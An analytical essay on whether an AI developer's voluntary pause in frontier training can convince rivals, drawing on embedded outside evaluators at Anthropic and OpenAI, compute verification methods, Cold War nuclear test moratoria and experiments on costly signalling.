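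In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, a rival should now treat the silence of OpenAI's staff as weaker evidence that a pause is real.

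Chip monitoring works best at sites the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking large-scale AI work. At a declared site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the work to check the developer's description of it. Checking that the chips stay switched off would be simpler, but a developer that pauses to do safety research needs many of them running.

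### What happened to the promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called them "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". The evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access and would check that the company kept its safety commitments, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access too.

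By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

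Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival would have good reason to trust METR more than Accenture.

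OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it offered them access to resources such as source code, unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But the assessments are limited. METR's first covers a single large training run, while Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI announced a pause, a rival could not count on any of them to confirm it.

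Safety researchers complain that this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An evaluator with the same right could reveal that a company had refused to confirm a pause.

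The companies set these limits mainly to protect secrets. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of intellectual property, security or technical infeasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In a project separate from the embedded evaluators, METR studied Anthropic's speed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

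Charnock and colleagues add a legal reason for a developer to refuse outside evaluators, which is that letting them in may create records that others can use against the developer. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

These are fair reasons to hide how a model works or what an incident involved, but weaker reasons to hide whether a training run has begun. A company could therefore let outsiders verify a pause without giving them full employee-like access.

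### Who decides when the pause ends

Even a pause that outsiders have fully verified may end the next day. A fixed end date is the easiest promise to check, and it lets a rival know how long it would have to hold back in return. But with a fixed date, the developer may restart before it has solved the problem that made it stop. If two developers plan to restart on the same day, each may also be tempted to start slightly before the other.

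Other pauses last until the developer is satisfied. Anthropic combined this rule with a minimum. Its delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to the Associated Press. Rivals could find out if the company broke the minimum if an evaluator reported when training started. After the six weeks, they would have to rely on the company's judgement of its own progress. An extension would be stronger evidence of commitment than the original announcement because the company would be giving up more, but a company whose project was running late might also extend its pause.

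A developer could instead promise not to restart until an outsider agrees. This promise constrains the developer only if the outsider can refuse and the developer can't choose a different one. An evaluator that can only publish its findings can embarrass a company that restarts too soon, but can't stop it. Charnock and colleagues discuss escalating serious concerns to a company's board or to a government body. The law Amodei proposes would go further and let regulators block training when they judged the risks unacceptable. A pause imposed this way would be more likely to last, but rivals would learn less from it about the developer's motives, because the developer would have no power to end it.

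A developer can also promise to stay paused until a rival resumes. This limits how much ground it can lose and gives a rival that has also paused a reason not to restart. But each has to watch the other, and a false alarm could end both pauses. Suppose each of two developers has a 5 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has restarted. The chance that their pauses survive a year without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent. Cutting the monthly chance to 1 per cent raises this to 79 per cent. To guard against false alarms, the developers could agree to investigate before responding, though a developer that had really restarted would gain ground in the meantime.

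### When restarting is easy

A pause is weaker evidence of commitment when the developer can easily restart, because it risks less by pausing. The invented developer from earlier gains 10 if its rival believes it is committed. For each month without work, it loses 2.5 if it is uncommitted and 1 if it is committed. If a two-month halt were enough to convince the rival, an uncommitted developer would lose only 5 by halting, so it would halt too. But if stopping means breaking up the team, and rebuilding it takes another three months, an uncommitted developer would lose 12.5, more than it could gain. A committed one would lose only 5, so it would still pause.

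A delayed training run is among the easiest pauses to reverse. Engineers can return to their old teams, and Anthropic can use the restricted computing clusters it has set up for its next run. Selling chips, cancelling orders for new ones, or losing specialists to other companies would be harder to undo, although rivals that hired the specialists might speed up.

But a pause that is hard to reverse is not always better. A developer that knew it couldn't restart would need to trust its rivals much more before it stopped, and it couldn't respond if one of them cheated. Two developers that distrust each other may therefore do better to start with a reversible pause that outsiders verify, even though this would prove little about their motives.

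### Pauses by states

A state that wants to keep racing can move work from a company that has publicly paused to a military laboratory or another company. It can also spend far more on deception than a company can. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and billions more to defeat verification. Investors can't sue a government for misleading them about such a project, and no international court could force the United States or China to keep its word.

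Rivals would have to rely more on their own intelligence gathering. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find data centres with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment, whereas a site a tenth that size uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single test suggests. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

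Satellites don't need the other state's consent, but surveillance aircraft need access to its airspace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorised each side to use such technical means of verification and forbade the other to interfere. A state that pauses without a treaty has made no promise not to interfere. It could invite foreign inspectors to its known data centres, but they would see only what it had declared.

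Whistleblowers might reveal the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects some to come forward, because states would probably sign such an agreement only if concern about AI was already widespread. Whistleblowers are less likely to come forward when one government announces a pause alone, especially if it punishes people who reveal state secrets.

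A pause also becomes harder to verify the longer it lasts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, and that new training methods can spread the work over smaller sites. If the computing needed halved every year, a project that would take 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need fewer than 10,000 in about three and a half years. Satellites that could probably have found the project at the start of the pause might then miss it.

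## How have states read each other's unilateral moratoria?

States have announced halts to weapons tests since the 1950s, and some governments have since opened their records of how officials interpreted a rival's halt. These records are often better evidence of what officials believed than public replies, which governments write partly for political advantage. They show that officials most wanted to know whether the rival had any tests left to do.

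### Osgood's arms race in reverse

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to start disarming without negotiating an agreement. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side would announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out and invite the other to respond in kind. If the other did, the next step could be bigger. Osgood had already explained the idea to a meeting at Harvard, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He argued that the great powers were geared to answer each other's moves, so the habit that drove the arms race might also reverse it.

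Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of Osgood's rules. The risk a state takes in each step should depend on how far the adversary has reciprocated, and the steps should extend beyond weapons to trade, science and law. The adversary shouldn't be able to predict the steps, but the state must announce each one before carrying it out. The state must be sincere, because Osgood expected insincerity to become obvious, and it must keep going for a considerable time, even without a reply.

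In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. These aims conflict, since a hostile state can also safely copy a small, reversible step. In his reassurance theory, Kydd addresses the same difficulty by looking for stakes that only a trustworthy state would accept. But Osgood also wanted to pressure the adversary to respond, which could work even on a government that doubted the other side's motives.

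The table compares four moratoria.

| | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped first | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union | United States |
| Was it ahead? | No | Probably | Not in space weapons, but its missile modernisation was further along | It had shown it could destroy a satellite but had no dedicated weapon |
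| What it gave up | Very little at first | Tests in the air, but not underground | Little at first, more over 19 months | Very little |
| How others could check | Seismographs, which worked less well than expected | Detection from a distance | Seismographs, plus an offer of inspections | Tracking of debris |
| How the rival read it | As opportunistic | Apparently as sincere | Mostly as propaganda | As welcome but cheap |
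| What followed | A joint halt of nearly three years | A treaty the same year | No joint halt, but talks on verification | A UN resolution, but no matching pledge from Russia or China |

### A halt that a distrustful rival matched

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) uses American records to show how little Washington trusted the offer. The Soviet Union had just finished a test series, the United States was about to begin one, and the CIA had expected the announcement for months. President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, that it seemed "peculiar" to promise a halt in headlines and add in small type that tests might resume if the United States went ahead with its long-announced series.

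Each of the two powers prepared a test series, carried it out, analysed the results and then prepared the next. A state that halts at the end of a series therefore gives up nothing until the next one is due. If it runs one series every twelve months, it misses no tests in a five-month halt but a whole series in a nineteen-month halt. A rival should therefore measure a halt from the date of the next planned series, not from the announcement. The Soviet Union was testing again by September 1958, so it had probably given up very little.

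Eisenhower considered the Soviet halt opportunistic but agreed to stop testing from 31 October. His advisers disagreed about which side would gain. The deputy secretary of defence thought a halt would hurt the United States militarily, while the president's science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, made an argument that didn't depend on Soviet motives. He said that as long as the United States insisted on testing, world opinion would shield the Soviet Union from pressure to accept other American proposals.

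Both sides added tests before the halt. Eisenhower enlarged the series he had planned, and the Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. It carried out two more in the first days of November, after the halt was supposed to have begun, but Eisenhower disregarded them.

Doubts about detection then weakened the moratorium. Results from the last American tests suggested that monitors could detect underground explosions only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger, not 5 as experts had thought. The United States therefore wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. By February 1959 a State Department official was telling the White House that propaganda had become more important than agreement in the talks. The formal halt expired at the end of that year, but neither side resumed full-scale testing for another twenty months. Eisenhower did approve a few explosions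 with yields below a pound of TNT, which McDonnell says violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated on the testing moratorium, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. But officials still feared it would cheat later. After a hostile summit with Khrushchev in June, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to end the negotiations so that the Soviets would seem to be at fault. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

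McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt at all, since a halt would have preserved an American lead. The timing was convenient, so a short halt required little sacrifice, but that doesn't explain why Soviet leaders kept to a long one.

### Kennedy's halt in June 1963

In April 1963 the magazine editor Norman Cousins returned from Moscow and told Kennedy that Khrushchev was frustrated with Kennedy's response so far. According to American University, Kennedy asked how he could reassure Khrushchev of his sincerity, and Cousins urged him to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War. Kennedy gave the speech at the university on 10 June. He said the United States would not conduct nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that it would not be the first to resume.

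The promise did not cover underground testing and would lapse if another country tested in the atmosphere. It also avoided the disagreement over inspections, because atmospheric explosions are much easier to detect from a distance than underground ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Khrushchev later praised the speech to the American diplomat Averell Harriman. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers within five days and that the two sides agreed on a hotline within ten. The Soviet Union refrained from atmospheric tests while negotiators worked on what became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Bunn adds that both powers reduced military budgets, troops in central Europe and production of nuclear material for weapons.

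This is the best evidence for GRIT among the four cases, but it doesn't show that the halt caused the response. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Kennedy also announced in the same speech that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. The two governments had therefore arranged to negotiate before Khrushchev could react to the halt. Khrushchev's praise may have been sincere, but he gave it to an American official he had business with.

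It also isn't clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

The exchange of gestures slowed that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had succeeded too well, because the Soviet Union began to make offers of its own. The American government then had to match them or spoil the new mood, while its allies, especially West Germany, objected more and more. A state that pauses to reassure a rival may therefore come under pressure to do more than it intended.

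### Nineteen months without a matching halt

The archives contain more evidence about the Soviet moratorium of 1985, which *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reconstructs in detail. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, told President Reagan of the halt by letter on 28 July and announced it publicly the next day. It was to last from 6 August until 1 January, or longer if the United States also stopped. Gorbachev extended it several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it only after a further American test in February 1987.

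Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just beforehand. Soviet modernisation of nuclear forces had also slowed, while the American programme was at full pace. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many officials remembered how the earlier moratorium had ended and were determined "never to be taken in again".

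The way Gorbachev announced the halt made American officials more sceptical of it. A White House memorandum called it a "grandstand call", and Matlock thought the Soviet government typically told the public and the other side at the same time when it expected no agreement. The White House did much the same when it rushed to publish its own offer before Gorbachev's announcement, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the offer as a distraction.

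American officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences. They were at least partly right. The Soviet planning paper reprinted in Hoover Press' *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* begins with a ban on nuclear testing, and Bidgood and Revill note that the paper describes how limits on tests could restrict American work on space weapons. This doesn't show that Gorbachev was insincere, since a government can want both to end an arms race and to slow the part it is losing.

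The Soviet moratorium was the best test of Osgood's rule about persistence. By August 1986 the Soviet Union had gone a year without testing, yet FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that the latest extension seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's Western critics. A government that only wanted publicity would also have had a reason to continue, because each month that the United States did not join made it look worse. Some scholars cited by Bidgood and Revill think that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce distrust. Two of them, Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, saw this effect mostly among the American public and US allies, and in only a few Reagan officials.

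According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev asked visiting members of Congress in April 1986 why, if his offers were propaganda, the United States didn't test his intentions by accepting one. One answer is that the United States wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons. Reagan had concluded in December 1985 that it would have to do so for as long as it relied on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reports that a State Department spokesman said in August 1986 that a moratorium was not in the country's security interests. The United States would probably have refused to join even if it had fully believed Gorbachev.

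Time reported that the administration had dismissed the moratorium as a ploy but began to listen when Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing too. Experts from the two sides started meeting in July 1986. In 1988 the two countries held a joint experiment in verifying tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited nuclear explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive discussion of test limits, though it produced no new limits while it lasted.

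### A pledge that cost almost nothing

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth and hit a satellite. It was the first country to make this promise, according to *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022). Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test.

The US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests required little change. The United States had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and the Secure World Foundation's *SWF Applauds US Policy to Commit not to Conduct Destructive ASAT tests* (2022) said the pledge made explicit what had been implicit policy since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the wording still allowed tests against simulated targets, which create no debris. The United States also stood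 to benefit from the pledge, since debris in orbit threatens its satellites too.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the pledge "a step in the right direction" but noted that the United States had already completed its tests, according to EurAsian Times' *Stop The Hypocritical Practice*. Reagan had made the same complaint about the Soviet Union in 1985. Ryabkov also asked whether Washington would now reconsider Russia's moratorium on deploying medium-range missiles.

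In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, writes that 54 companies in 17 countries have also endorsed the commitment not to conduct them, and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider making it legally binding. But the other major space powers have not reciprocated. Tong Zhao, another contributor, describes the Russian and Chinese responses as negative and suggests that countries outside the rivalry should propose such measures. If Zhao is right, a rival may judge a pledge by who makes it as well as by what they give up. Only public statements are available for this case, so nobody outside the Russian and Chinese governments can be sure what their officials believed.

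### Keeping to the limits of an expired treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to its limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump rejected the proposal (Höller, 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*). He called the treaty badly negotiated and wanted a new one that included China, which refused to take part.

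New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would observe the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to abandon them. According to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, Axios had reported that negotiators discussed an informal six-month deal, but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so each side had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other complied.

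In March, Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that both countries seemed to be observing the limits informally. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported in August that there was no dialogue between them and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In November, Russia and its allies said they regretted that nobody had put the offer into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

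The offer therefore produced no agreement, although it may have preceded several months of parallel restraint. Such restraint is weak evidence of commitment, because a state that can't expand its arsenal quickly will stay within the limits anyway. Stefanovich acknowledges a similar objection to the moratorium on medium-range missiles, which Russia kept from 2019 to 2025. Critics could argue that Russia deployed few of these missiles because its industry couldn't build them.

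States can sometimes keep up such restraint for decades without trusting each other. India and Pakistan have not tested nuclear weapons since 1998, despite repeated crises and without a treaty. But suspicion can end such restraint. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Days later Putin asked his government for proposals on resuming Russian tests.

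### How much a few cases can support

All five of these initiatives involved the United States and either the Soviet Union or Russia. Historians also tend to study halts that led to a treaty or failed conspicuously, and seldom those that nobody noticed. The cases therefore can't show how often a rival will answer a pause. Bidgood and Revill likewise say that their own three cases can suggest hypotheses but not general rules.

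Gorbachev got no matching halt in 1985 but answered President George H. W. Bush's arms cuts within days in 1991, and any of several differences between the two cases could explain why. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy many of its shorter-range nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October. Bush had phoned him before the broadcast, the two leaders already had a good relationship, and both countries had largely finished modernising their forces. The cuts were also large, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's would save about 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. Even in 1991, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them.

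The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, found virtually no evidence that other states reciprocate American restraint. Soviet leaders did respond quickly in 1963 and 1991, which counts against so sweeping a conclusion. But they had other reasons to act, so neither case proves that American restraint caused the response.

The cases are most alike in how rivals judged what a state gave up by halting. In 1958, 1985 and 2022, the other side pointed out that the state making the promise had already done its tests. The objection is sensible, because a state with no commitment to restraint would also be willing to stop at that point. Whether a rival halted in return is a poorer guide to what it believed, since Eisenhower matched a halt he distrusted and Reagan would probably have rejected a halt even if he had trusted it.

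### What is missing when a company trains software in private

McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when cheating is difficult to conceal. Other states can detect an explosion in the atmosphere or a shattered satellite without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no comparable trace outside the data centre, so it most resembles a small underground explosion, the kind of test that undermined confidence in the 1958 moratorium.

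A nuclear test is also a distinct event that is hard to replace in a weapons programme. Gorbachev defended his moratorium by arguing that nobody could upgrade nuclear weapons without tests. Other work can make up for a postponed training run much more easily.

Governments also knew a good deal about each other's test schedules. Eisenhower could see that the Soviet halt was convenient because he knew a Soviet series had just ended and an American one was about to begin. A developer's rivals seldom know its original schedule, so they can't tell whether a pause falls in an ordinary gap between training runs.

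Biological weapons may be a closer parallel, because forbidden research is hard to distinguish from legitimate work. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The United States then destroyed its stocks, converted its facilities and let the Soviet health minister visit one of them. Sergei Rogov, a senior Russian scholar, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. The Soviet government nevertheless changed its position in the negotiations, and states signed a treaty banning biological weapons less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement.

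## How do people actually read costly restraint?

Each historical moratorium happened only once, so nobody can say how a rival would have read the same halt if it had cost more. Experimenters can vary the cost of a signal and keep everything else the same. But most of their experiments concern threats to fight, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to promises to hold back.

### Do receivers notice what a sender pays?

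In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested sunk costs in three experiments. Senders were randomly assigned high or low resolve, and each could back a threat by paying an unrecoverable cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. In theory, only resolved senders should have paid, so a payment should have convinced any receiver. Resolved senders were more likely to pay, but receivers gave way no more often to a threat backed by a payment than to a free one. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers online and 56 per cent in a laboratory at MIT.

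If some senders with low resolve also sent the costly signal, receivers had reason to doubt it, but not to ignore it. A developer that gives up a little progress may assume that its rivals see the sacrifice as clearly as it does.

Quek later tested whether larger costs make a threat more credible, using the four kinds of cost that a pause can combine. In these experiments, 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

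| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost. The ratings fell slightly, though chance could explain that. Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they may have taken a small payment as a sign that X wouldn't make a large one. A rival might read a six-week pause the same way if it thinks the developer could have managed six months.

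Most of a pause's cost comes in instalments, which were the least convincing type of cost. Even an instalment cost of 10 produced no statistically clear improvement over a free threat. Quek suggests that people discount future costs. If so, a pause should become more convincing as the developer loses ground, but the experiment did not test this, because participants rated the threat only once, before X had paid anything. Reducible costs were the most convincing, and even a cost of 2 raised the rating by almost a point. A developer might therefore gain more credibility from a modest deposit that it forfeits if it restarts early than from adding a few weeks to its pause.

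In the four conditions where X paid nothing, the average rating still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone apparently made a bigger difference than the highest sunk cost did, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) uses a survey experiment to compare decision makers from Israel's parliament, the Knesset, with the public. Sunk costs and tied hands both made a threat look more resolute to both groups. The politicians differed considerably among themselves, and the differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Two chief executives with equally long careers in AI could therefore disagree about a rival's pause because one is generally more suspicious of competitors.

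### Signals meant to reassure

There is less evidence on reassurance, which is closer to what a pausing developer wants. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to study how Americans interpret a costly concession by an adversary. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the signal drove opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes.

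Some of this pattern could arise without bias. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, two observers who give the evidence the same weight can end up disagreeing more than they did before, if one started out much more doubtful. With or without bias, a pause may have the least effect on the rivals who most need persuading.

*Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) compared how a representative sample of the American public read hostile and conciliatory signals. People took it as good evidence of hostility when a foreign state mobilised a small part of its army, but didn't take it as conciliatory when the state withdrew even a large part. This is the closest of these experiments to a pause, and it suggests that rivals would more readily see a small acceleration as hostile than a long halt as conciliatory. But the participants were judging a foreign army, whereas rival developers have often worked together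 and hired each other's staff, so they may start out less suspicious or have better-founded suspicions.

Stopping can also make someone look unreliable. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had stuck with a course of action despite poor prospects than to people who had backed out. Those who persisted did prove more trustworthy, later returning 15 per cent more. A developer that halts a project might lose some trust for the same reason. It might avoid this by announcing beforehand which test results would make it stop, since stopping would then mean sticking to its plan.

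A costly signal is also a doubtful predictor of what the sender will do next. LEVYNA, a research group that studied signals of commitment in more than 2,200 people, found that costly signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly when people had to decide quickly. But these signals didn't consistently predict who would cooperate later. When people had time to think, the cooperative ones more often chose less costly signals, which were better predictors. This suggests that a bigger sacrifice isn't always better evidence of commitment. A rival therefore has reason to keep watching a developer after a costly pause, especially one announced in a hurry.

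### Does anyone punish a broken promise?

A public promise to stay paused binds a developer only if someone will punish it for restarting early. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) looked for such a penalty in a survey experiment. Americans who read about a country invading its neighbour disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the beginning. Neither president intervened, so the extra disapproval was for the broken threat.

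In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) objected that this penalty seldom matters in real crises. Leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said, and foreign governments may not notice that a leader has anything to lose at home. Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek cites, found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

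These findings are compatible because an experimenter can show participants a clear threat that is then clearly abandoned, while a politician can avoid being clear about either. A developer can do the same by announcing a pause without an end date. Even if the developer makes a clear promise, a foreign rival may not know how the developer's employees would react to an early restart. Tomz also tested a threat to fight, whereas the penalty for breaking a promise to cooperate seems weaker.

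### How long do people hold out?

If people quit a war of attrition when theory predicts, a rival can work out from the quitting time how much the quitter was willing to bear. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, tested the predicted quitting times with 282 participants in Mannheim. In the main version, two players competed for a prize of 100 units while a clock ran. Each player knew their own cost per second but only the range of the other's, for example 2.2 to 4.4. The player who stopped the clock lost, and both paid for the time that had passed.

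With that range, a player whose cost is 3.3 should hold out for about 18 seconds. Players planned to stay about 18 per cent less time than predicted, or 15 seconds for this player. They didn't move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds. Collusion doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, since players who met a new opponent every round behaved much the same as players who kept one for six rounds.

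When participants named their limit in advance instead of watching the clock, the shortfall was only about 8 per cent, which could be chance. Perhaps people give up sooner when they can see their losses mount, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell. Dislike of risk would also make people quit early, but it can't explain a difference between the two versions because the risks are the same in both.

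An observer who applied the theoretical rule to a player who quit at 15 seconds would estimate the player's cost at about 3.4 instead of 3.3, which is a small error. Differences between players could cause a larger one, because most players responded less to their own costs than they should have, and some hardly responded at all. Quitting times are therefore weaker evidence about an individual than the theory implies.

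Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, found a closer match. They ran 3,800 contests in which firms decided when to leave an overcrowded market. The less efficient firm usually left first, at close to the predicted time, and it made little difference whether the contest involved losses or gains.

Both experiments support the usual inference that the side that withdraws first can bear less. In a contest with no accident risk, that inference is usually right. A developer that pauses for safety has to persuade its rivals that their contest does carry accident risk.

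### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people play a game in which two companies race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

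Choosing Unsafe also put the winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser kept its small earnings however often it had chosen Unsafe.

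People chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The planned comparison between the two higher levels found no effect. Participants' risk tolerance, which Fernández Domingos and Han measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

The payoffs may explain why the danger mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected payoff from some simple plans in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

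| Player's plan | Rival's plan | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
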